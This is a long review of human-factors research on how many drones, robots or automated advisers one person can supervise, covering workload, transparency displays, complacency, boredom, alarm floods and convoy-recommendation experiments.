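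Four drones were too many for both single operators and teams. Some single operators stopped looking at the fourth video feed, and the teams of four talked constantly to coordinate. Porat and colleagues suggest that one person does better when the drones' views overlap, because that person doesn't have to tell anyone else what they have seen, and that a team does better when the views are unrelated.

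Researchers have not settled how crews of remotely piloted aircraft should divide their work (Marshall, Sanderson and Neal, 2023, *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew*). *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) studies this question with a desktop simulation of how the effort of coordinating adds to the complexity of the work.

### What changes when units are added

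Supervising two units at once is harder than supervising them one after the other, even if the total work is the same. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, tested this with 12 students and two automated systems, one that recommended unmanned vehicles for search tasks and one that kept a ship on a set path. When students monitored both systems at once instead of one at a time, their average workload on the NASA-TLX scale rose from 39.8 to 48.3. Their self-rated awareness on the SART scale fell from 25.0 to 16.6, though higher demand alone lowers a SART score.

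Mixing the two kinds of system had a smaller effect, raising workload from 42.7 to 45.4. It lowered awareness only when students monitored both at once. Xu and colleagues attribute the extra effort to needing a different mental model for each system.

A second experiment with 22 students compared displays that gave only basic information with ones that also gave the automation's reasoning. Adding the reasoning reduced average workload from about 42 to 36 and raised accuracy from about 75% to 82%. It also did part of the students' work, by showing the calculated scores behind each recommendation and helping to diagnose abnormal readings on the ship, so an explanation that only gave them more to read might not have had the same effect.

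*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated wildfire search in which five aerospace students each began with three drones and had more than six by the later phases of a 30-minute mission. Their average workload rating rose from 2.9 in the first ten minutes to 5.9 and then 7.8, while their average rating of their own awareness fell from 9.6 to 6.2 and then 4.0. The search area also grew during the mission, so the extra drones were not the only cause of these changes.

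The students tended to direct each drone individually at first, then switched to commanding teams of drones when the fleet grew. Those who did not switch said they distrusted the automation because it was not transparent or reliable enough. Poor transparency limited how many drones these students could handle, because they kept doing work they could have delegated.

The other students, who commanded teams of drones, still sometimes had to deal with technical faults on individual drones or steer a sensor by hand to pinpoint a fire. Planke and colleagues observed that students sometimes failed to step in because they were busy elsewhere, were overwhelmed by the information on the screen, or assumed the automation would solve the problem.

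The size of a fleet can also change during a mission, as units fail or new ones join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) examined such changes in two online studies, with 16 and 18 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of a flock of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

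People's workload ratings for the same number of drones depended on how many had been in the previous clip. When the swarm had grown by two or four drones, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when its size had not changed. When it had shrunk by two, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as if the earlier effort had not yet worn off. Changes of eight or more drones largely removed these differences in workload, but accuracy fell after increases of that size and improved after decreases.

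Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change prompts people to start afresh. This explanation is tentative. They had hypothesized that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, but the differences shrank, and they report no significance tests. Their results still suggest that a supervisor who can cope with 20 drones may do worse just after the fleet grows from 8 to 20.

A supervisor's workload also depends on how often the automation asks for a decision. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied people who supervised a network of different unmanned vehicles. The vehicles' software divided up the tasks and from time to time prompted the supervisor to consider a new plan. The researchers compared three rates of replanning and found that rapid replanning could cause high workload, which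 made the whole system perform worse.

Participants who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans of their own increased their workload and kept the network from working at full capacity. Those with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and performed better. A fleet that one supervisor can manage may therefore be too much for another who keeps overruling the software's plans.

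### Why the numbers differ so much

The jobs that these studies call supervising or controlling have little in common.

| What the supervisor did | What the orders applied to | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Used drone cameras for three separate tasks | Individual drones | Three, too many for seven of ten people |
| Searched for wildfires | Individual drones or teams | More than six, with high workload and low awareness |
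| Monitored drones' technical health | No orders, only monitoring | 15 to 17 |
| Watched air traffic and weather for delivery drones | Mostly the operation as a whole | 80 to 100 |
| Ran missions with a robot swarm | Mostly groups | About 100, some of them simulated |

The studies also judged success by different standards. The military operators with three cameras failed because they could not finish the task. The Wing pilots succeeded because their workload stayed normal and they answered questions about the situation well. In the OFFSET exercise, the commanders completed their missions, although many robots dropped out when they met simulated hazards. A swarm commander could still complete the mission after losing track of one robot out of 100, while losing track of one camera out of three meant failing at a third of the job.

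Even when the jobs are similar, the number of units one person can supervise depends heavily on whether the automation needs approval. Porat and colleagues compare earlier experiments in which people controlled 4 or 5 vehicles when the software waited for their approval before acting, and 8 to 12 when it acted unless they objected. People who only had to object could save time by letting a proposal pass unread, so the higher number does not mean that they understood what 12 vehicles were doing.

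One person can supervise even more units by commanding them in groups, because the work then grows with the number of orders instead of the number of robots. Ordering ten drones to survey a building takes about as long as ordering two, if the software chooses the drones. When the OFFSET commanders could not rely on the software for this, they had to query vehicles one at a time to put together a suitable group. One commander said that this left them "stuck in the mud", with no attention for higher-level tasks. An organization that assigns 100 units to one person because of such results therefore has to plan for the hours when the automation fails and that person can manage only a few.

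## What goes wrong when the supervisor sees too little?

A supervisor who can see what a unit is doing, but not why, often cannot tell a sound action from a faulty one. Suppose one of her 20 drones turns away from the area it should be searching. It may be avoiding a storm, or its navigation may have failed. The two look alike on a map that shows only positions, so she has to guess whether to leave the drone alone or order it back.

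If the supervisor can't tell one case from another, she may as well treat them all the same way. Suppose 75% of the drones' unexpected moves are sound. If she allows them all, she is right 75% of the time, but if she allows a random half and stops the rest, she is right only 50% of the time. So she accepts every move, including the faults. But if a single fault could bring a drone down on a crowd, she may do better to order every drone back, and then she loses all the sound moves. The same lack of information can therefore lead to misuse or disuse of the automation, depending on how much harm a fault could do.

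Experimenters use two percentages to measure how well people tell good advice from bad. The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that a person accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong ones that she overrules. Someone who accepts 80% of the correct recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones has a high hit rate but no ability to tell them apart. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with such judgements, expresses this ability as a single number, the sensitivity or d′:

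d′ = z(hit rate) − z(1 − correct rejection rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the person who accepts 80% of all recommendations, whether correct or wrong, d′ is 0. If she accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, d′ would be about 1.

### Out of the loop

People who monitor automation instead of doing the work themselves tend to lose track of the situation, which researchers call being out of the loop. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists three causes: people watch less closely because they trust the automation, they get less feedback than they did when they worked by hand, and they take information in passively instead of acting on it. A better display can restore the missing feedback, but it has less effect on trust and passivity.

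According to NASA slides on why people cope badly with automation failures, a person may not notice that something is wrong, or may notice but not understand what it is. The slides' example of complacency is a China Airlines flight that went into a barrel roll after the crew failed to monitor engine thrust. Lack of practice makes matters worse, because manual skills fade when people do not use them, and a supervisor usually has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong.

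One experiment suggests that a display that shows too little impairs people's ability to predict what a robot's actions will lead to more than their knowledge of its current status. Selkowitz and colleagues, whose participants monitored a robotic mule, also tested awareness with SAGAT-style questions. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that participants knew the robot's current status about equally well with every display. They predicted the outcome of its actions better when the display included its projections than when it showed only its status, or only its status and reasoning. This advantage was no longer significant once the display also included uncertainty.

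### The automation conundrum

More reliable automation does not solve this problem, because it gives the supervisor less reason to pay attention. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which people become less aware of critical information and less able to take over as the automation they oversee becomes more capable and reliable. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summary, lists complacency, excessive trust and boredom among the causes and reports that all of them get worse as the automation improves.

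Better automation can still make the whole system safer, even when the conundrum holds. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and an alert supervisor catches 80% of the errors. Ten slip through. An improved fleet makes only ten errors, but its supervisor has grown complacent and catches 20% of them, so eight slip through. The system is slightly safer, but anyone who assumed the supervisor would still catch 80% would have expected only two errors to slip through.

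### Experiments with an automated adviser

Several research groups have tested whether seeing more of the automation's reasoning improves people's judgement. Typically, the participant directs a fleet of unmanned vehicles and, for each mission, chooses between the plan the software recommends (Plan A) and an alternative (Plan B).

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave each participant eight missions with each of three displays. The sparsest display showed only the plans. Another added the software's reasoning, as text and as a graphic whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the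 commander's intentions.

| What the display showed | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Bhaskara reports the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and the increase in each, and the other figures are calculated from these. A participant who approved every Plan A without looking would have been right 62.5% of the time. With the sparsest display, people did only about six percentage points better. The fuller displays increased neither response times nor workload. However, each person saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so an individual's rejection rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

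In a larger experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found a narrower benefit. Each of 131 students chose between two vehicles for 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, weigh these by their importance to the mission, and adjust for conditions such as rain on the route. The software recommended the wrong vehicle in 25% of missions.

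In half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the software gave to each factor. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, with bar charts of the scores it had calculated and symbols for the conditions it had included. These are the averages for the 64 students who saw no other information about the advice:

| | Basic display | Detailed display |
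|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 |

The detailed display reduced disuse but hardly affected misuse. Sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 2.18, mostly because people accepted more of the correct advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the software in general. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, although the display contained evidence that those recommendations were wrong. For example, if the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the chart.

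The acceptance and rejection rates imply that the students chose the right vehicle in roughly 82% of missions with the basic display and 86% with the detailed one. In 20 practice missions without the software, the same students had been right 84% of the time and had taken 14 seconds per decision. With the basic display, the software therefore saved them time but did not clearly make them more accurate. (The comparison is rough, because they were still learning the task during practice.)

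Two things may explain why Mercado's participants became much better at rejecting wrong advice and these students did not. Mercado's software was wrong more often, in 37.5% of missions instead of 25%, which gave people more reason to check it. Mercado's participants also improved most when the display showed what was uncertain, which may have helped them see where to look.

The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment saw a label with each recommendation that rated the software as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew the labels stood for 90% and 60% confidence, and the software was right that often. On average the labels did not help. Students rejected 74% of wrong recommendations with the lower label but only 64% of those with the higher one, and they accepted more of the correct recommendations with the higher label. The labels changed how readily students agreed with the software,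 but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. The 64% is a rough figure because only five in every hundred recommendations were both wrong and labelled "highly" confident.

Gegoff and colleagues came closer to testing the automation conundrum. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, people in the experiment knew beforehand how reliable the software was. More transparency helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with reliable software may not have looked closely enough at the extra information to check the advice.

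Time pressure limits what a display can achieve. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to assign a vehicle. With 12 seconds, people made more mistakes and reported a higher workload. More transparency improved their accuracy without changing their workload, but it did not make up for the lost time. A supervisor with many units will often have less than 12 seconds. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examines letting users choose how much the display shows, but that choice does not give the supervisor more time.

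However, Bhaskara and colleagues reported in 2021 that in an experiment of this kind, more transparency made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong and more likely to accept wrong advice. Reviews of the wider literature on balance find that transparency helps, although in some experiments with vehicle convoys, adding further detail removed the gain from showing the software's reasoning.

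The adviser experiments also do not fully explain why a fuller display improves decisions. In theory, it does so by improving awareness, but Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft did not measure awareness, and of the five studies in Bhaskara's 2017 review, only the one with the robotic mule did. The better decisions may have come from better awareness, or simply from having the relevant sums on the screen.

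### Why more information can take less effort

Workload did not rise with a fuller display in Mercado's experiment, and it fell slightly in the 2024 one, even though people had more to read. The likely reason, as van de Merwe and colleagues suggested, is that the display gave people information they would otherwise have had to infer. Suppose one vehicle needs 14 minutes to reach the search area and another needs 16, but rain on the first vehicle's route will add four minutes. With the basic display, the student has to search the map for relevant conditions, find the rain, add four to 14, and remember the result while working out the other factors. She then has to infer from the recommendation whether the software took the rain into account.

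The detailed display shows a bar for 18 minutes with a rain symbol above it, next to a bar for 16 minutes. If the software overlooked the rain, the first bar shows 14 minutes and has no symbol. The student still has to look at the map to notice that something is missing, but she no longer has to do the sum or guess what the software did.

Lower effort can also mean that people check less. In another experiment with the same kind of task, some decisions were worth more money than others, and participants could pay to check the software's advice with a calculator. When more money was at stake, they checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. Those with the more transparent display paid for fewer checks, but their decisions were no more accurate and their workload was no lower. People with the less transparent display spent longer on high-stakes decisions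 than on low-stakes ones, but those with the more transparent display did not. The more transparent display saved people money and time, but it is hard to say whether it also made them complacent, because in some cases it may have shown them what they would otherwise have paid to check.

Complacency might also explain why the students in the 2024 experiment worked faster and agreed with the software more. Their improved sensitivity suggests that the detailed display did help them, but their rejection rate didn't change, so the display didn't help in the cases where a supervisor is most needed.

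### Too little to do

Having too little information is a different problem from having too little to do. A supervisor with a sparse display may be busy searching for what it leaves out, while one with an excellent display may miss a failure because nothing has needed her attention for an hour. Adding detail to the display helps the first supervisor, but not the second if she has stopped watching it.

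Boredom is common in military drone operations, where shifts can last up to 12 hours (MIT News, *Driving drones can be a drag*). In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. Software did most of the planning and needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted almost half the time. They checked their phones, read books or got up for snacks, and became less able to stay focused as the hours passed.

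People could still perform well while distracted. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the person in second place scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He switched back to the screen periodically, which was enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. People needed to act only 5% of the time, but they kept themselves busy for 11% of the time.

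*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles* (Hart, 2010) gives more reason for concern. This thesis came from the same laboratory and seems to describe the same experiment. Participants who paid more attention performed better, especially at tracking targets. More active participants did better at finding and destroying targets, but their activity hindered the automation's tracking.

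If looking back regularly is enough, a designer might try prompting people to do so. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested this in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, with nine students who each supervised four vehicles in two four-hour sessions. In one session, they heard doorbell-like chimes at a rate that rose and fell. The chimes did not improve their scores, and some students found them confusing because they were already watching the screen. The group was distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier study, so there was little distraction for the chimes to reduce. The most distracted student scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them. This is a single case, but it suggests that reminders should depend on whether the person is paying attention.

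*Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues, 2019) examines how accuracy changes during a long, easy watch. In the experiment, 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours, with about two small tasks a minute. In the easier main task, students counted green diamonds among other symbols on an image. In the harder one, they checked whether software had correctly marked the enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones. The software's recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for some students and 60% for others.

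Students became less accurate on the tank task over the two hours, particularly with the less reliable software. They also accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as time went on, although Wohleber and colleagues had reasoned that tired people might accept more to save effort. Since accuracy fell, the students were not getting better at rejecting bad advice. Boredom and fatigue evidently do not always make people complacent, and a supervisor near the end of a dull shift may reject sound advice.

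People may monitor better if they can act on what they notice. Wohleber and colleagues describe an experiment by Gunn and colleagues in which people watching for threats to a drone detected fewer as a session of about half an hour went on. In a follow-up by Parsons and colleagues, people could destroy each threat they detected with a mouse click, and the decline disappeared.

### One recommendation at a time

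Most of the adviser experiments asked people to judge one recommendation at a time. In the 2024 experiment, the program announced every mission, presented two vehicles and told the student afterwards who had been right. Real supervisors often have to notice for themselves that a decision is due. In Cummings and Mitchell's study of four drones, problems that participants had not noticed caused most of the waiting. An experiment that points out every decision cannot show whether a fuller display would make such problems easier or harder to spot.

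Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft acknowledge that their task lacked the complexity and multitasking of real operations and that their participants were novices. They add that experts more often monitor automation and step in when necessary than respond to separate proposals. An earlier experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft was slightly more realistic because it added a second, non-automated task. More transparency still improved accuracy without slowing decisions or raising workload, but it again made people more inclined to agree with the software.

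If each of 20 units asked for one decision every five minutes, and each decision took as long as in the 2024 experiment, the supervisor would spend 79% of her time making these decisions with the basic display and 71% with the detailed one. She would also need time to check the units that had not asked for anything.

The studies of long watches have the opposite weakness. Their participants supervised several vehicles for hours, but the researchers varied the workload, the alerts or the software's reliability, and never how much of the vehicles' reasoning the display revealed. The studies therefore cannot show whether a fuller display would help a bored supervisor catch a failure when she looks back at the screen.

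## What goes wrong when the supervisor sees too much?

Suppose one of the supervisor's 20 drones again turns away from its search area, but this time the screen explains that it is avoiding a storm, based on a four-hour-old weather report. This saves her from guessing, but the explanation can also do harm. It takes time to read and may distract her from a more urgent message about another drone. If she can't tell how far to trust a report that old, she may leave the decision to the software. And if the storm makes all 20 drones turn at once, their explanations will arrive faster than she can sort them.

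All of these problems can look like information overload, but they need different solutions. For example, a shorter explanation takes less time to read, but it doesn't help a supervisor who has read every word and still doesn't know what to conclude.

### Time to read

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ships' navigators to work out what an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes plans for a person at a remote control station to supervise ships with such systems and take over when necessary. The researchers created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four displays that showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input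 data.

More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without raising their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic raised workload and slowed comprehension with every display. It also generally lowered awareness, though it did not reduce the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning when the display was transparent enough.

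A ship often has minutes to avoid a collision, so a few extra seconds of reading can be worth it. Van de Merwe and colleagues still advise developers to take care with such displays where time is critical. Reading the reasoning took time, even though workload ratings did not change. A navigator who reads at a comfortable pace may feel no extra strain, but any other ships she supervises have to wait.

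Students in the experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, by contrast, made decisions faster with the more detailed display, which did some of their calculations for them. The ship display may have saved less work, but its information was carefully chosen. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes the ship experiment, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor needs to know, and developed the display in workshops with five. A display with less carefully chosen information might well have raised workload.

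In some jobs there is almost no time to read. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe the Patriot air defence system, whose automatic mode gives operators about 15 seconds to veto a decision to fire. In 2003 Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft. They judge 15 seconds too short to deal with false targets on the radar and to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly. An explanation that takes five seconds to read would leave ten for these checks, so it would help only if it shortened them by more than five seconds.

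### Explanations from several drones at once

Even a message that takes only three seconds to read can cost much more if the supervisor has to find it among others. If nothing makes it stand out and she reads *n* messages in random order, she reads on average

(n + 1) ÷ 2

messages before she has finished the one she needs. With four messages this takes 7.5 seconds, and with 20 it takes 31.5.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied what people notice when a display explains the decisions of several drones at the same time. They first showed 26 students recordings of simulated search missions with an early version of the display. Most of the students (83%) could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. They then redesigned the display and tested it with five new recordings, each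 about 90 seconds long. Seventy-eight crowd workers watched one recording each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

Two of the recordings contained the same pair of events. One drone found a person and began to track them, while another reported mist that wasn't there and flew lower and slower. In one recording, a short label next to each drone named the event and the drone's response. In the other, a box also gave the reasoning, the changes in speed and altitude, and images from the drone's camera. With the short labels, 64% of the crowd workers understood both events and the drones' responses, but with the detailed boxes 48% did. The median workload ratings were almost the same (86 and 84.5 out of 100), so they didn't reflect this difference in understanding.

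The two groups also differed in what they noticed most reliably. With the short labels, 88% were fully aware that a drone had found a person. With the detailed boxes, 87% were aware of the mist, which was a false report and matters less in a search for people. One experienced participant complained, "I only had time to read the event details for the purple drone."

These figures fit the idea that detail hides what is important, but the evidence is weak. With 78 people spread over five recordings, the gap between 64% and 48% may be due to only a few people, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang report no significance test for it. People also complained more about things happening too fast (22 comments) than about too much information at once (8). A slower mission might have left them enough time for the detailed boxes.

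People were less likely to check all the drones' reports when there were more events. When only one drone reported an event, more than 80% of the crowd workers looked at its video to check the report, or said they wanted to. When two drones reported events, most people looked at one video, but only about 20% looked at both. Explanations that people don't check can mislead them. In a recording with a single event, a drone wrongly identified an object as a person, and five of the seven experienced participants believed it.

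Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' mistakes. Their experiment can't show this, because every recording included some form of explanation. People might have accepted the same mistakes without any.

### Alarm floods

An alarm should save the supervisor from searching through messages, but it can't when hundreds of alarms go off together, as they did at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

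As Cummings and colleagues describe the accident, a pump failed and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but stuck open, letting cooling water escape. No instrument showed the operators that the valve was still open or how much water was left around the reactor core. They relied on the water level in another part of the system, the pressurizer, and concluded that all was well. Meanwhile, hundreds of alarms and warnings went off within a very short time. The operators concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the evidence against them, and part of the core melted.

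The operators therefore had too many signals to follow, but no light showing that the valve was open. Fewer alarms would not have supplied that information, and a light would have helped only if they had noticed it among the hundreds of other signals.

Alarm floods occur because one fault can trigger many alarms. When a pump fails, pressures, temperatures and water levels change throughout the plant, and each change can set off its own alarm. Suppose ten alarms arrive every minute and an operator needs ten seconds to deal with each. She clears six a minute, so the backlog grows by four a minute. After ten minutes, 40 alarms are waiting, and she won't reach the newest for almost seven minutes. The queueing formula for average waiting time no longer applies, because it assumes that the operator is busy less than 100% of the time. The wait keeps growing until the alarms slow down or she starts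 to ignore some.

Refineries, chemical plants and similar facilities now have targets for alarm rates. Under ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm management standard, an average of about six alarms an hour per operator is acceptable, and about 12 is the most one person can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood. The numbers are approximate, because the manageable rate depends on the plant, the operator's skill and the kind of alarm.

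If the same targets applied to drones, a supervisor of 20 could accept an average of one alarm from each drone every three hours and 20 minutes. With 100 drones, the average would have to fall to one alarm from each every 16 hours and 40 minutes. In the standard, an alarm is a signal that requires a response, so a drone's report of a change of course wouldn't count towards the limit. If a designer made every such report an alarm, the alarms would quickly exceed the limit.

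### The first convoy experiment

The problems described so far arose because people had too little time to read or sort the information. An experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory suggests that one extra piece of information can do harm even when people have time to read it. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had 60 people, with an average age of 21, each supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles: their own, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. They completed three missions of about half an hour each.

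Software called RoboLeader recommended six times per mission that the convoy leave its planned route to avoid a possible danger, such as a bomb. Two recommendations were wrong, and participants could recognise them from their commander's messages, which reported whether the danger was real or had passed. While following these messages, participants also had to look for threats in the vehicles' camera images and answer questions about the situation.

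There were three groups of 20. The first received only the recommendation. The second also received the reason, for example that there might be a bomb on the route. The third received both, plus the age of the information behind them, such as one hour or six hours.

| Averages in the first experiment | Recommendation only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
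| Correct recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Right decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Time per decision | 7.6 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The sensitivity row, which shows how well each group told good advice from bad, is a rough calculation from the group averages. Someone who accepted all the advice would have made 12 correct decisions.

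Showing the reason for a recommendation cut the number of wrong recommendations that people accepted by almost two thirds, but also showing the age of the information undid most of this gain. Both changes were statistically significant. Right decisions overall fell from 15.7 to 14.7, which was not a significant drop. Individual results varied widely around these averages. Eight participants accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of these eight had seen no reasons.

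The group that made the best use of the software trusted it least. This group saw only the reason, and its average trust score was 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group that also saw the age averaged 61.6.

### Overload or ambiguity?

Overload seems an unlikely explanation for this pattern. Wright and colleagues had predicted the pattern, with the reason as a helpful amount of information and the age as too much, and in places they write that the extra information began to overwhelm people. But the age was a single number at the end of a one-line message. The simulation also paused after participants acknowledged a recommendation and didn't resume until they made their decision, so they had plenty of time to read the number.

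The other measurements also show little sign of overload. People who saw the age did not take significantly longer to decide or report a higher workload. They reported less time pressure than the group that saw only the reason (46 compared with 62 out of 100) and less frustration (34 compared with 49), though these differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. They were also more aware of what was around the convoy.

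Wright and colleagues suggest that people who saw the age of the information may have withdrawn from the route decisions, which would explain why they reported less time pressure and were more aware of their surroundings. That is possible, but if a low workload rating counts as a sign of overload just as a high one does, no workload rating could be evidence against overload.

Wright and colleagues' other explanation is ambiguity. Nobody told the participants how to use the age of the information. A bomb reported six hours ago may still be there, or someone may have removed it. Participants who couldn't tell which may have deferred to the software. This explanation fits the measurements better, but the experiment didn't test it, because adding the age made the message both longer and more ambiguous.

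Another experiment could separate the two explanations by telling half of the participants what the age implies. If they still accepted more wrong recommendations than people who saw only the reason, ambiguity would not be the cause. There is some evidence that such instructions help. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants did a simplified ship collision task with an imperfect software adviser. Those who learned beforehand which factors the adviser considered followed its advice more and performed better. Instructions given beforehand also take no reading time during the task.

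### The second convoy experiment

In the first experiment, the map showed dangers only on the planned route. Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 other people and a map that also showed dangers on the alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer, listing each danger with a weight (high, medium or low). The last group again saw how old each piece of information was.

| Averages in the second experiment | Recommendation only | With the reasons | With the reasons and their age |
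|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Right decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Time per decision | 10.9 seconds | 12.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

This time, neither the reasons nor their age made much difference. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted wrong advice, rejected correct advice or made the right decision.

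With information about the alternative route, people accepted only one wrong recommendation on average even without any reasons, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. But they also rejected more than four times as many correct recommendations, so less misuse came with more disuse. Their sensitivity hardly changed (1.5 instead of 1.4), which means they had become more inclined to reject any recommendation but not much better at telling good advice from bad.

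Wright and colleagues think the map caused this, because it showed one possible danger on the planned route and two on the alternative, which gave people more reasons to refuse the detour. They therefore advise caution in comparing the two experiments. More information can lower acceptance in other settings too. Simon, Rauffet and Guerin (2024) found that, in a highly critical situation, people followed an automated adviser less when it showed its projections. Whether that helps depends on whether the advice was right.

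The second experiment does show one possible sign of overload, which was not visible in the route decisions. The group with the longest messages, which listed up to three dangers with three weights and three ages, spotted an average of 40 threats in the camera pictures. The group that saw the reasons without the ages spotted 48. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the researchers tested many others. Still, overload should appear in this task, because the cameras and the messages competed for the participants' visual attention.

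### Does performance peak at a middle amount of information?

Wright and colleagues predicted an inverted U, a curve that rises to a peak and falls again, with people doing best when given a moderate amount of reasoning. The idea goes back to a 1908 experiment in which the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to tell a light box from a dark one and gave them electric shocks for mistakes. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with shocks of moderate strength. When the difference was obvious, they learned faster the stronger the shock, so there was no peak.

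Later psychologists replaced the strength of the shock with a person's arousal or stress. Cummings and colleagues draw the curve with workload instead, and the claim about displays replaces workload with the amount of information. This last step is doubtful because people who saw more information in Mercado's experiment, the ship experiment and both convoy experiments did not report a higher workload. So even if performance peaks at a moderate workload, we can't infer much from that about how much a display should show.

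A simpler argument for a peak compares the time each item on a display takes to read with the time it saves. Suppose each item takes three seconds to read. The most useful item saves the supervisor ten seconds of other work, the next saves five, and the third saves two and a half. Her net saving is seven seconds with one item, nine with two and eight and a half with three, so two items are best. If she supervises 20 units instead of one, the reading time and the savings both grow twentyfold, and two items per unit are still best. The peak moves towards less information only if some demand on her time grows faster than the number of units, as the time to find one message among many can.

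This argument assumes that the designer adds the most useful items first. The convoy experiment added the reason first and the age of the information second, which produced a peak in performance. In the reverse order, performance might have dipped and then recovered. Because the items differed in kind and not only in number, a peak in the middle may be due more to the last item added than to the total number of items.

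To show convincingly that supervisors perform best with a moderate amount of information, an experiment must compare at least three amounts and find clearly better performance in the middle than at both ends. An experiment with two displays, such as the comparison of short and detailed drone explanations, can only show which one is better. Testing five or more amounts would show where performance peaks. The items of information should also be equally clear, and researchers should repeat the test with different numbers of units.

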